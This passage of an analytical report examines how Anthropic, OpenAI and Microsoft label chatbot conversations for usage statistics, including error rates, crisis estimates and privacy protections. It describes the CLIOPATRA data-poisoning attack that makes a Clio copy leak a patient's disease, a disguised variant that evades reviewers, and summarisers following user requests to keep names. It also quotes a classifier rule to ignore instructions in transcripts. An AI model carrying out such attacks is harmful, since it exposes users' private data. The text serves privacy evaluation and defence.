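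A facet can produce misleading results if it requires an answer that the conversation doesn't contain. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, a facet covers each user's attitude to running, and someone who asks for book recommendations might be recorded as disliking running because reading suggests a preference for sitting still. If a facet requires a fault to be named in every conversation, the results will exaggerate how often things go wrong. Anthropic recommends offering a "not applicable" option or first screening out conversations to which the question doesn't apply.

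Stanford did this for most of its facets, but not for politeness, where Claude had to choose one of five levels. Claude labelled 81.5% of conversations "blunt", but the definitions of "blunt" and "neutral" overlap. "Translate this into French" is both a bare request with no softening language ("blunt") and a matter-of-fact request without the usual politeness markers ("neutral"). The figure probably shows that most people don't say please to a chatbot, which isn't enough to conclude that they are curt with it.

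Screening causes a different problem, because it changes what a percentage refers to. Shao and colleagues report that 56% of assessable conversations involve consequential work, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Anthropic's announcement describes this as "over half of Claude conversations". But Claude found no task to assess in 34% of conversations, so the share of all conversations is about 37%. Claude taught the user something in 67% of the conversations that passed a screen for learning, or 47% of all conversations.

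### Judging feelings and behaviour

Clio's published accuracy figures are for topics. Several facets in the pilot required harder judgements, such as whether a user was frustrated or whether friction had been productive. Anthropic warns that the original tests did not cover facets about users' emotions or the model's behaviour, and that nobody should cite the 94% or the 3% in support of them. In the closest of the 2024 tests, Claude rated how concerning conversations were, from 1 to 5. Its ratings correlated well with those of human reviewers, at 0.84, where 1 means identical rankings. But safety tools had already flagged half of the sample, which makes the worrying conversations easier to tell from the rest.

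Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, show how much harder such judgements can be. They had GPT-4o-mini label WildChat conversations by whether the user's task was completed, partly completed or not completed. Each researcher then labelled 300 of the conversations without seeing the model's labels. They agreed with each other on 62%, and with the model on 52% and 39%. Many of their disagreements were over conversations with no real task, such as when someone typed "Hi" and left. The sample deliberately contained equal numbers of each label. They estimate that, on the natural mix of conversations, they would agree with the model 72% and 81% of the time.

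These numbers come from a different model and a different question, so they don't show how accurate Clio is. But the same difficulty applies to Clio, because a label can't be very accurate if two careful people can't agree on what it should be.

Oxford's early finding about warmth deserves particular caution because Claude judged both its own warmth and the user's mood from the same text. If a friendly tone on one side makes Claude rate the other side more favourably, the two labels will rise and fall together even if the user's mood never changed. METR, by contrast, checked Claude's estimates of how long programming tasks take against known times from an earlier study of developers, and found that they were correlated.

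### Why two runs give different clusters

Anthropic estimates that roughly 10% of Claude conversations cover more than one topic. Clio places each conversation in a single cluster, so a study of 250,000 conversations would count about 25,000 of them under only one of their topics. For the user who first wanted a leave letter and then asked about morphine, Clio does better than a title model because it reads the whole conversation, and its summary may well mention both subjects. But Clio then groups the conversation under either letter writing or medication advice, so an analyst counting the other topic will miss it.

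The clusters also change from run to run, even on the same conversations. Claude may describe the same request in slightly different words each time, which moves it on the map. Because there are no gaps between groups, a small move can put the request in a different cluster. One topic can split into several clusters because Claude described it in several ways, while smaller topics can be lumped together. Anthropic also merges clusters that are too small to release, even if they describe different activities.

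For this reason, Anthropic advises researchers not to use the sizes of open-ended clusters to measure how common something is. If a medication cluster grew from 2% of conversations in one run to 3% in the next, people might be asking about medicines more often, or k-means might have placed the cluster's boundary differently. A question with fixed answers, such as "Does this conversation ask about medication?", is better for counting, and the clusters can then show what kinds of medication questions people ask.

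## How OpenAI and Microsoft classify conversations for usage studies

For their large usage studies of 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Microsoft wrote lists of categories in advance and had a model assign each message or conversation to one of them. These categories keep the same definitions from month to month, unlike Clio's clusters, but the researchers can only find uses they thought to list.

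### Five questions about each ChatGPT message

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, took a random sample of the messages that people on ChatGPT's consumer plans sent between May 2024 and June 2025. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a news summary of the study, puts the sample at 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations. (OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the company's announcement, gives 1.5 million conversations, probably because someone confused conversations with messages.)

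Software first removed names and other identifying details. A language model then read each message, along with up to ten earlier ones for context, and answered five questions:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Is the message part of the user's work? | Yes or no |
| What is it about? | 24 topics, which the researchers combined into seven groups |
| What kind of reply does the user want? | Asking (information or advice), Doing (a finished piece of work) or Expressing (neither) |
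| Which work activity does it resemble? | 333 categories, mostly from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations |
| How satisfied does the user seem? | A rating of the interaction's quality |

Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critical review of the study, reproduces the prompt for the work question. The prompt gives "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of non-work. The model must answer only 1 or 0 and must not follow any instructions in the transcript, since otherwise it might rewrite the HR complaint instead of classifying it.

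Labelling each message separately helps when a conversation changes subject. In the chat about the leave letter and the morphine, the letter would probably count as work because it resembles the HR complaint, although asking for time off isn't really doing a job. The morphine questions would count as non-work and Asking. Their topic is less obvious, because "Practical Guidance" includes health advice and "Seeking Information" covers facts, and a question about the hours between doses involves both.

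A one-digit answer also protects privacy better than a sentence, because a classifier that can only return 1 or 0 cannot include a name in its output. Clio's summary of the Jailbreak question did include one.

### The clean room

To compare occupations, the researchers needed to know users' jobs, so they used a data clean room. HBS AI Institute's *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT* describes this as an arrangement in which an outside vendor held the data and researchers could run only pre-approved queries. The queries returned results only for groups of at least 100 users.

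United Nations University presents this minimum as a protection for the study in general, but *How People Use ChatGPT* ties it to the employment data in the clean room. For the ordinary labels, the paper relies on removing identifying details and on a rule that no researcher reads messages.

As in the study of emotional well-being on ChatGPT, the published results are aggregate, but the labels were linked to users' accounts at one stage. To work out how people in sales use ChatGPT, researchers must first match each user's labels to that user's job.

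### How often people agreed on the labels

Chatterji and colleagues checked their prompts on WildChat. Annotators labelled 149 messages, and the researchers compared their answers with each other and with the model's. Thoughtful Technologist quotes the agreement between annotators as kappa, a measure that allows for lucky matches:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

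A kappa of 0 means that people agree no more often than they would by chance, and a kappa of 1 means that they always agree. Kappa was 0.46 for topics and 0.13 for the quality of the interaction.

In the ChatGPT data, the three largest topic groups had 28.3%, 28.1% and 21.3% of messages. Two people guessing at random in those proportions would agree about 22% of the time. If the WildChat messages had a similar mix, the topic kappa of 0.46 would mean that the annotators agreed on about 58% of them, with only seven groups to choose from.

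The quality labels did worst because a user who leaves without replying may have got what they needed or may have given up. OpenAI's announcement describes Asking as "a growing and highly rated category". This claim deserves little weight to the extent that it relies on the automated quality label.

The test was also small, with only 149 messages. If a model matched the annotators on, say, 85% of them, its true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 90%.

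A blog post also titled *How people use ChatGPT* explains how the privacy rule limited checks on the labels. Researchers can normally label a random sample of the real data by hand, measure the error in the model's labels, and correct the totals. Here nobody could read the real data, so they used public conversations instead. This check is fragile because any difference between public and private chats may grow over time, but it was probably still the best one available under that rule.

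Thoughtful Technologist tested the classifier on an invented conversation that was entirely about work until a casual final message, which the classifier labelled non-work. The review treats this as misclassifying the whole conversation, but the study samples and labels individual messages, so a stray "thanks" affects only one message. A stronger example is "Could you tell me how this email should look more professional?", which the classifier labelled Asking, although the user presumably wanted a better email.

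### How far errors could move the findings

The finding that got the most attention was that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% during the study. How much of that rise could be due to labelling error?

If the classifier mislabelled 10% of work messages as personal and 10% of personal messages as work, reported personal shares of 53% and 73% would correspond to true shares of about 54% and 79%. Errors like these pull every share towards one half, so the real rise would be larger than the reported one. One-sided errors affect the individual shares more than the rise. If the classifier mistook 15% of work messages for personal ones and never did the reverse, the true shares would be about 45% and 68%, which is still a rise of more than 20 points.

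Thoughtful Technologist suggests that the trend might reflect classification bias. For bias to explain all of it, a classifier that made no errors at first would have to end up labeling 43% of work messages as personal. Since the prompt stayed the same, its error rate could rise that much only if people began writing about work very differently. Some users may have stopped explaining their jobs once ChatGPT could remember them, which might explain part of the rise, but hardly most of it.

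The other main finding was that practical guidance, seeking information and writing together make up nearly 80% of use. This total is fairly reliable, because confusing guidance with information doesn't change it. But practical guidance led writing by only 28.3% to 28.1%, so almost any labelling error could reverse their order.

The study left out business plans, which may matter more than the errors. The 73% figure describes only personal accounts and would presumably be lower for ChatGPT as a whole.

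### OpenAI Signals

In 2026 OpenAI turned the study into a regular publication called OpenAI Signals. *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the figures to September 2026 and keeps the labels Asking, Doing and Expressing. Each month's sample contains 100,000 messages, according to OpenAI's *Data Dictionary*. Sampling error is at most about 0.3 percentage points for worldwide figures, but about 3 points for a subgroup with 1,000 messages. Labelling errors add to this, and a larger sample does not reduce them.

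In its report introducing Signals, OpenAI (2026) lists minimum group sizes and differential privacy among its protections. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much one person's data can change a published result, and OpenAI achieves it by adding random noise. Signals also leaves out users who say they are under 18 and those who have opted out of having their chats used for training. Users can therefore keep their chats out of Signals, which they can't do with safety checks. However, the statistics miss people who care enough about privacy to change the setting, and those people may use ChatGPT differently from other users.

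Some results look robust because the differences are too large for a few wrong labels to remove. For example, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for Doing at work as outside work.

In June 2026 OpenAI reported that users had tried twice as many distinct tasks six months after signing up as in their first 28 days. It sorted messages into 53 categories with a classifier and counted every category a user had ever reached. This count can only go up, and classification errors also raise it. If someone sent 300 messages about cooking and the classifier mislabeled 2% of them, about six messages would get wrong labels, each of which could add a task the user had never tried. People probably do try more kinds of tasks over time, but the doubling may overstate the increase.

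To produce this figure, OpenAI also had to keep labels account-linked for months.

### Microsoft's Copilot report

Microsoft's much larger study, *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025), used classifiers to label 37.5 million conversations with Copilot, the company's chatbot, from January to September 2025. The researchers sampled about 144,000 conversations a day and excluded business and education accounts. No researcher saw a conversation. Software removed identifying details, but the sample kept the country, date, time and type of device.

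Microsoft gave each conversation one of 30 topics and, independently, one of 11 intents, such as "Searching" or "Advice". Both lists sensibly include an option for conversations too vague to label, such as "Hi Copilot". Without it, the classifier would have to assign a specific purpose to a greeting. Because Microsoft labels whole conversations, a chat that covers two topics is recorded under only one, as in Clio.

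On phones, "Health and Fitness" was the most common topic at every hour of the day. On computers, "Work and Career" overtook "Technology" between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. Costa-Gomes and colleagues interpret the phone result as a sign that people treat Copilot as a confidant, but the labels can't show that, because "Health and Fitness" covers exercise as well as medical worries. On phones it appeared most often with "Searching", and that combination could describe someone looking up the calories in a banana or someone frightened by a lump.

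The paper reports no test of the labels against human judgement. It also gives ranks instead of percentages, so readers can't tell how far first place is ahead of second. "Religion and Philosophy" climbs in rank during the night, which the researchers describe as introspection, but it could climb without any more conversations about philosophy because people stop asking about work.

Still, the labels show some patterns that random labelling would not produce, which suggests that they roughly work. In August, programming ranked above games on weekdays and below them at weekends, and in February "Relationships" spiked on Valentine's Day.

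Microsoft has described the process in two ways. *It's About Time*, the paper, describes classifiers running over "deidentified conversation logs" and does not mention keeping summaries. In a blog post with the same title, Costa-Gomes and Spielman (2025) write that the system "only extracts the summary of the conversation" and that they learn the topic from it. The two accounts may be compatible, if one model summarises the cleaned log and another classifies the summary.

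The difference affects both accuracy and privacy. A classifier that reads only a summary can't use details the summary left out. A stored sentence about a user's illness is more revealing than the two labels "Health and Fitness" and "Advice". Either way, the blog post's sentence describes what the researchers work from, and isn't evidence that Microsoft deletes the conversations and keeps only summaries.

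### Estimating rare crises

Errors that barely affect a 73% share can badly distort a share of a fraction of a percent. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many people show signs of a mental health crisis. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* notes that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, and the last column below is calculated from that figure.

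| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Implied number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One person can appear in several rows, so the numbers should not be added together. For suicide, the user figure includes only explicit indicators, while the message figure also includes implicit ones.

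OpenAI warns that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly. The problem is the same as in the earlier base-rate example, but here it distorts an estimate instead of leading a reviewer to the wrong person. The share of users that a classifier flags has two parts:

flagged share = (recall × true share) + (false-positive rate × share of everyone else)

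OpenAI's post gives neither the recall nor the false-positive rate, and it does not explain whether the percentages already allow for errors. If 0.15% were simply the share of users flagged, the true number could be any of these:

| Recall | Other users wrongly flagged | True share | Number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 0.30% | 2.4 million |
| 80% | 0.05% | 0.13% | 1 million |
| 80% | 0.10% | 0.06% | 500,000 |
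| 80% | 0.14% | 0.01% | 100,000 |

Across the last three rows, the false-positive rate changes by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the estimate falls by 90%. All three classifiers would correctly label more than 99.8% of users who showed no such signs. The same change in the false-positive rate would barely affect the figures for work and non-work.

Counting flagged users accurately is harder than counting flagged messages, because each message a user sends is another chance for a mistake. In mid-2025 the average user sent about 26 messages a week, based on totals from Chatterji and colleagues. If a classifier checked every message and wrongly flagged one in 17,000, and the errors fell evenly across users, it would flag about 0.15% of users in a week even if none of them were suicidal. OpenAI doesn't describe its method in enough detail to show whether it works this way, and it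 could reduce these errors by having a second model check each flag.

OpenAI's user figure counts only people who show explicit indicators, so it would also miss someone who is planning suicide but only asks which medicines are dangerous together. Even specialists would disagree about some cases. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether ChatGPT's answers in such conversations were acceptable, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, and judging a stranger's intent is probably no easier.

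The 1.2 million figure is therefore best read as a rough order of magnitude. We also can't tell from it whether ChatGPT makes anyone suicidal, since some people in any group of 800 million would be in crisis anyway. But even the lowest number in the table, 100,000 people a week, is plenty of reason for OpenAI to care how its model answers them.

Counting users again requires account-linked labels, but OpenAI presents the figures as measurement and does not mention acting on the particular accounts it counted.

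OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer estimate in 2026. ChatGPT now has 1.2 billion weekly users, and 0.15% of them would be 1.8 million people, assuming that newer users resemble the earlier ones and that a classifier would still flag the same share. OpenAI cautioned in the original post that its later measurements might not be directly comparable with the ones reported there.

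## Can the summaries leak private information? Tests of Clio and a formal alternative

Unlike OpenAI's numerical estimate of users in crisis, Clio's output is text, so a detail that one person typed could end up in a sentence that analysts read. The public can now read some of these sentences too, because Anthropic released the clusters from its pilot with outside researchers alongside *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026).

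### Clio's four privacy layers

Tamkin and colleagues count as private any information that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff. Research runs of Clio have four layers of protection:

1. The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to leave out identifying details.
2. Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
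3. The model that describes each cluster also has instructions to leave out private information.
4. A further model, the auditor, rates every cluster name and description for privacy, and Clio removes those that score badly.

Safety runs omit the second and fourth layers, because staff use them to find the accounts involved.

In the morphine example, the first layer should reduce the details about the 81-year-old father and his two drugs to "a parent's pain medication". If the summary included his age anyway, the conversation would still be grouped with many others about medicines, and the model describing that cluster should mention only what those conversations share.

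The auditor's scale runs from 1, for text that identifies an individual, to 5, for text with no identifying details. A 3 means the text might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. Anthropic accepts anything rated 3 or higher. The scale measures whether a text could identify someone, not how sensitive it is. For example, one sample in the auditor's prompt describes a user's severe suicidal thoughts, and its correct rating is 5.

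The design works best if the layers fail on different details. If three models each missed one private detail in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would miss the same detail once in 1,000 cases. But the three models in Clio are all versions of Claude, so a private detail that one misses may well get past the others. In the worst case, three layers would protect no better than one. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the failures could coincide.

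In a test of Clio's layers on 5,000 Claude conversations, the auditor rated the text at three stages. It gave a 1 or a 2 to about 10% of the raw conversations and about 1.5% of the summaries. It rated almost all the cluster descriptions 5 and a few 4, so the fourth layer had nothing to remove.

They also tested the auditor on 1,237 examples. About half contained fictional private details, such as names and addresses, that models and staff had inserted into harmless cluster descriptions. The auditor classified 98% of the examples correctly.

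This is fairly good evidence that names and addresses rarely get through the process in ordinary use. It is weaker evidence about other details, because the same auditor screens the output and measures the leaks, so any private detail it misses is counted as safe. The test also probably covered few clusters. Tamkin and colleagues assume 100 conversations per cluster in their cost estimate, and at that size 5,000 conversations would make only 50 clusters. Finding no leak in 50 clusters is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 6%.

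### Names that models don't recognise

A model can leave out a name only if it recognises the word as a name. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) collected more than 12,000 real names for *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, each one letter different from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. Albanir, a rare Brazilian name, resembles Albania, and the surname Adomite resembles the mineral adamite. They put each name into two-sentence passages where it could refer to either a person or a thing, such as one that begins "I managed to find traces of Adomite at the work site."

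Twelve language models then looked for personal details in the passages. Their recall was 20% to 40% lower for these names than for popular American first names. Recall was lowest for names that resemble minerals. GPT-5 found only 12% of them, compared with 97% of the popular names.

The passages are deliberately misleading, and people struggle with them too. In a survey, 204 volunteers recognised about two-thirds of a selection of names that the models often got wrong. Most real conversations probably offer more clues about whether a name refers to a person.

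Pham and colleagues also ran Clio's published summary prompt on Claude to summarise user requests to paraphrase the same passages. The ambiguous name appeared in 3.9% of the summaries, despite the prompt's instruction to omit all proper nouns. The figure rose to 18.2% when the user had also asked the chatbot to keep the name exactly as written, apparently because the summarising model followed that request.

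These averages cover large differences between types of name, so the first layer protects some people less than others. With the extra request, the leak rate was under 1% for names that resemble organisations but 35% for names that resemble minerals. Popular names leaked in 7.6% of summaries with or without the request, mostly because some of them, such as Austin and Virginia, are also places.

The auditor would have caught many of these leaks. Its average rating of the summaries with leaked names was 2.3, below Anthropic's cut-off, but the average for mineral-like names was 3.4, which would pass. In a real run, a leaked name would also have to get from one summary into a cluster description, which a model writes from 50 summaries. The study therefore shows a weakness in the first layer, but not that names reach analysts.

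It also raises a question about the third layer. Tamkin and colleagues describe an instruction to leave private information out of cluster descriptions, but Pham and colleagues point out that the published prompt doesn't contain one. Anthropic may have put the instruction in the prompt's space for additional criteria, though the one published example of such criteria concerns only the wording of cluster names.

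### CanaryBench

Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, tested whether secrets in conversations reached published descriptions. Mehta generated 3,000 short artificial conversations and hid marked strings called canaries, such as invented email addresses and phone numbers, in about 60% of them. Software grouped the conversations into clusters and described each cluster. A canary that appeared word for word in a description counted as a leak, so nobody had to judge what was private.

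In one run, at least one canary (a planted secret string) leaked in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any (96%), but only 51 of the 1,835 canaries leaked (3%). Each cluster's description quoted a few example conversations. Because most conversations contained a canary, the quotations were likely to include one, but the great majority of canaries were never quoted. The 3% is the relevant risk for an individual user, while the 96% matters more to a company deciding whether to publish such descriptions.

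Mehta then discarded clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and used a filter to blank out anything that looked like an email address, phone number, postcode or canary. No canaries leaked after these changes, which also reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. This was almost guaranteed, because Mehta had designed the filter to recognise the canaries. The filter would not have removed a description of someone's job, town and recent divorce.

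CanaryBench did not test Clio, which paraphrases conversations instead of quoting them, or any summaries written by a language model. Its main finding, that quoting users in a cluster description is unsafe, is not very surprising. The method is more useful than the result, since a company could plant canaries in a test run of its own system and count how many appear in the output.

### CLIOPATRA

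All of these tests concern accidental leaks. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) studies a deliberate attack in which an outsider plants conversations in the data that Clio analyses so that a cluster description reveals another user's private information.

The attack targeted a local copy of Clio, built from the published prompts, rather than Anthropic's live system. In the main experiment, each run contained 1,000 real WildChat conversations and one artificial medical chat, the target. The attacker knew Clio's settings and the patient's age, gender and one symptom, had a list of diseases the patient might have, and could read the cluster descriptions.

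Annamalai and colleagues repeated this for 100 target chats and four families of models. The attacker could decline to name a disease when the descriptions revealed nothing useful.

| Models running the copy of Clio | Chats for which the attacker named a disease | Share of those answers that were right | Right answers from guessing without Clio, for the same chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98% | 20% |
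| Gemma | 19% | 100% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% | 24% |

The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. The 17% figure for Claude is more relevant, because Clio runs on Claude and Anthropic wrote the prompts for it. All 17 answers were right in that case. With so few answers, the true precision could be as low as about 84%, which is still far better than guessing.

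The attack works less often on larger datasets. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the attack on the Claude version succeeded for 26% of targets in a dataset of 1,000 conversations, 8% in one of 10,000 and 2% in one of 100,000. Anthropic's pilot studies each used about 250,000 conversations. But Annamalai and colleagues argue that privacy has to hold for every user, and that revealing even two patients' diseases with near certainty is a serious breach.

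Annamalai and colleagues gave the auditor 163 cluster descriptions, across the four model families, from which the attacker had correctly extracted a disease. The auditor accepted all of them and rated more than half 5 out of 5. Its explanations cited the lack of names or places and described age and gender as common information.

This is defensible on the auditor's scale, because thousands of people might fit "an elderly man with a kidney infection". But someone who already knows that a particular elderly man has been ill can work out who it is, and the auditor has no information about what a reader already knows. Its 98% accuracy on inserted names and addresses does not apply to this kind of leak.

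Some of the information gets through the first layer without any attack. In the Claude version, 49% of the summaries of medical chats named the disease and 22% gave the patient's age. Naming the disease may not be a failure. Clio's prompt excludes names, locations and contact details, but not illnesses, and a summary of a medical question that omitted the illness would be of little use to researchers.

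Annamalai and colleagues reply that Clio's claim to preserve privacy is much broader than that list. They also adapted the attack to artificial programming chats that contained secret access keys, and recovered the exact key in 56% of cases. This is clearly a leak, but the user in each chat had told the chatbot to reproduce the key exactly, which made the key more likely to appear in the summary.

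Kairouz, who works at Google, also co-wrote the name-recognition study and the paper on Urania, Google's alternative to Clio. Because the three papers share an author, their criticism of Clio comes from a smaller group of researchers than three unrelated papers would.

### The Imperial College audit and Anthropic's threat model

When Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack to Anthropic, the company acknowledged the general risk and commented on how feasible it would be to carry out the attack. It also said it was exploring fixes, such as better filtering and tighter limits on who can use Clio.

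For its pilot, Anthropic had the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London run a separate audit. Anthropic gave the lab the clusters it was about to publish, $1,000 in Claude credits with an offer of more, and two weeks to try to identify users, but the lab identified none.

The lab did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the description contained phrases peculiar to that tool, but it could not connect the project's use to any person or organisation. Anthropic still plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, and to change how Claude writes descriptions so that they repeat fewer distinctive phrases from the conversations.

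Anthropic also gave the lab a threat model, a document that sets out what an attacker might want, know and be able to do. Anthropic based the attacker on the "motivated intruder", which guidance from Britain's data protection regulator describes as a competent person who will use any public resource to identify someone. Anthropic assumes that the attacker knows how Clio works, has read everything the company has published about the study and can use the most capable AI models.

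Under the threat model, an attack succeeds even if it only narrows a cluster to a small set of real people. How small the set must be depends on the subject, because narrowing a cluster to 20 people who like swimming is much less serious than narrowing one to 20 people who want advice on ending a relationship.

The harms it lists include inferring that a particular person has a serious medical condition, which is what the attacker in CLIOPATRA does. Anthropic and its critics therefore agree that this would violate users' privacy, but disagree about whether anyone could do it in practice.

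Anthropic considers an attack using planted conversations possible, but says the effort would be "far out of proportion to the reward". It announces the sampling period only after a study, so an attacker would not know when to plant conversations or which question Claude would answer about them. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in the random sample, form a large enough cluster, and get past the auditor and the staff who read the clusters before release.

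The argument about sampling is the strongest of these. If Anthropic sampled one conversation in 1,000, an attacker would need to plant about 50,000 conversations to get 50 into the sample. Even then, the target's own conversation would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sampled, whereas the CLIOPATRA experiments always included it.

Human review is less certain to help. Annamalai and colleagues tested a version of the attack that disguises the leaked information in a harmless-looking description. It succeeded for 25% of targets against the Claude version of Clio, compared with 26% for the undisguised attack. A reviewer looking for names and ages would usually have found none, though these figures don't show whether a careful reviewer would have noticed something odd.

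Annamalai and colleagues also correctly object that the Imperial audit did not test this threat. The lab received finished clusters, so it could not plant anything in the data. They add that opening Clio to outside researchers gives some people advance knowledge of a study's details, and that malicious users already send Claude large numbers of automated conversations.

Anthropic's threat model covers dishonest researchers only as people who might design a harmful study, and omits those who also plant conversations or tip off someone who does. Such a researcher would know the questions and might guess the sample's dates. METR's sample, for example, spanned the release of a new Claude model so that METR could compare usage before and after. This knowledge weakens the argument from secrecy but not the one from sampling.

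The audit and the attack tested different things, so both results can be correct. The audit is evidence that skilled people could not identify anyone from one set of clusters in two weeks. CLIOPATRA shows that all the automated layers can fail together when someone deliberately attacks them, although under conditions that favour the attacker. Neither result gives the probability of a leak in the next release or covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

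Damien Desfontaines, a specialist in differential privacy, had refrained from criticising Clio publicly while nobody had demonstrated a risk, and thought a formal guarantee might have been overkill. He now describes CLIOPATRA as a clever new take on an old attack.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy, which OpenAI uses for Signals, does not depend on predicting what an attacker will do. It adds noise that makes the published output partly random, so its guarantee is a limit on probabilities.

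Let M be the process that turns a set of conversations into published results, and let x and x′ be two sets that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every possible set of results E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and smaller values make it stronger. The number δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, such as 1 in 100,000.

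If ε is 1, then e^ε is about 2.72. Suppose a cluster description would appear 10% of the time without a user's conversation. With the conversation included, it could appear at most about 27% of the time. An attacker who sees the description therefore can't be sure that the conversation was included. If the attacker initially put the chance at 50%, seeing the results could raise that estimate to at most about 73%.

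The limit holds whatever else the attacker knows. It also holds if the attacker planted most of the other conversations, because the definition covers every possible dataset.

The noise is usually added to counts. In an example from Anthropic's threat model, a cluster has 100 conversations, and the published figures show low frustration in 70% and medium in 29%. Without noise, a reader can work out that the one remaining conversation showed high frustration, even though Clio withheld that category. With noise in the figures, this subtraction is no longer reliable. At an ε of 1, the noise in a simple count is no more than 3 in either direction about 97% of the time, which hardly matters for a large cluster but is enough to hide a single person.

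However, there is no obvious way to add noise to a sentence, so Tamkin and colleagues considered formal guarantees difficult to apply to Clio.

### Urania

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, got around the problem by making sure that the model writing the descriptions never sees the conversations or their summaries. Their system works like this:

1. A model summarises each conversation, and an embedding model turns the summary into coordinates, as in Clio.
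2. A noisy version of k-means chooses the cluster centres, and each conversation goes to its nearest centre.
3. The system adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops those that then fall below a minimum.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common ones.
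5. Another model writes a description of the cluster from those keywords alone.

The last step can't reveal anything about a conversation beyond what the keywords reveal. Even if the model in the first step fails to remove a name, the guarantee holds, because a name that isn't on the keyword list can't pass from the conversation into the description. A list built from private conversations could itself reveal something, so Urania can also add noise when building the list or build it from public data.

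An empty cluster can pass Urania's size check by chance. Urania then gives it random keywords, and the model describes a topic that nobody discussed. This is part of the privacy protection, because a reader can never be certain that a description reflects a real conversation.

The total ε is the sum of the ε used by each noisy step. Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio on a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured how many of the copy's topics Urania also found. The totals below include an ε of 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

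| Setting | ε for cluster centres | ε for keywords | Total ε | Topics that Urania kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | none | none | no limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest of the four privacy settings to about 300 at the strongest. Liu and colleagues blame the drop mainly on the noisy clustering, which places many cluster centres far from any conversation. Between the two weakest settings, the number of clusters fell by only 11%, but topic coverage fell by 36%. They suspect that the method systematically loses certain kinds of conversation, though they could not tell which.

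Even the "high privacy" setting does not give a very strong formal guarantee. With a total ε of 5, an attacker who began 1% sure of something about a conversation could, in the worst case, end up about 60% sure. Most real attacks would reveal much less than this limit allows. A total ε of 17 guarantees almost nothing, because it allows the odds to change by a factor of 24 million.

*A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) presents Urania as combining rigorous privacy with results that are useful for improving chatbots. There is some support for this. When a model compared the two systems' summaries of the same conversation, it preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time, perhaps because keywords produce shorter and more focused text. But the comparison covered one conversation at a time, so it couldn't show whether a whole topic had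 disappeared. In a separate test, both systems' summaries were poor, averaging below 1.4 out of 5.

Urania also protects each conversation separately, so its guarantee is weaker for a user who reveals the same thing in several. If someone has asked about the same illness in ten conversations, ε can be as high as 50 instead of 5.

Annamalai and colleagues tested their attack on Urania with ε set to 50 and to 25, which both give too little privacy for normal use. They also used the list of diseases as the keyword list, which favours the attacker. With Claude models, the attacker's precision fell from 100% against Clio to 65% at an ε of 50 and 48% at an ε of 25. With Qwen, precision stayed at 100% at an ε of 50 but fell to 51% at an ε of 25. Even a small amount of noise can make the attacker unsure, because a disease named in a description may have nothing to do with the target.

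### A version in use at Google

Google already uses a related approach to analyze how people use some of its products, including its Recorder app. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that processes data from users' devices inside trusted execution environments, sealed-off areas of a server's hardware. According to Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, each device encrypts its data and specifies which processing steps the server may use on it. The system's privacy guarantee covers everything a user contributes, however many recordings, and holds for any query an analyst runs.

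Tandon (2026) gives an ε of 1 per user for the step that discovers labels, a far stronger privacy guarantee than any setting in the Urania experiments. The system runs a small model with 4 billion parameters and handles up to roughly 100,000 inputs at a time. OpenAI samples that many messages each month for Signals, so the input limit need not stop a company from studying chatbot use this way. Model size may be a greater obstacle. Tandon reports that speed and memory constraints make it hard to run models above 20 billion parameters inside the protected hardware, and a small model is likely to make more mistakes when it labels a long or ambiguous conversation.

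## How Anthropic uses summaries to find misuse by individual accounts

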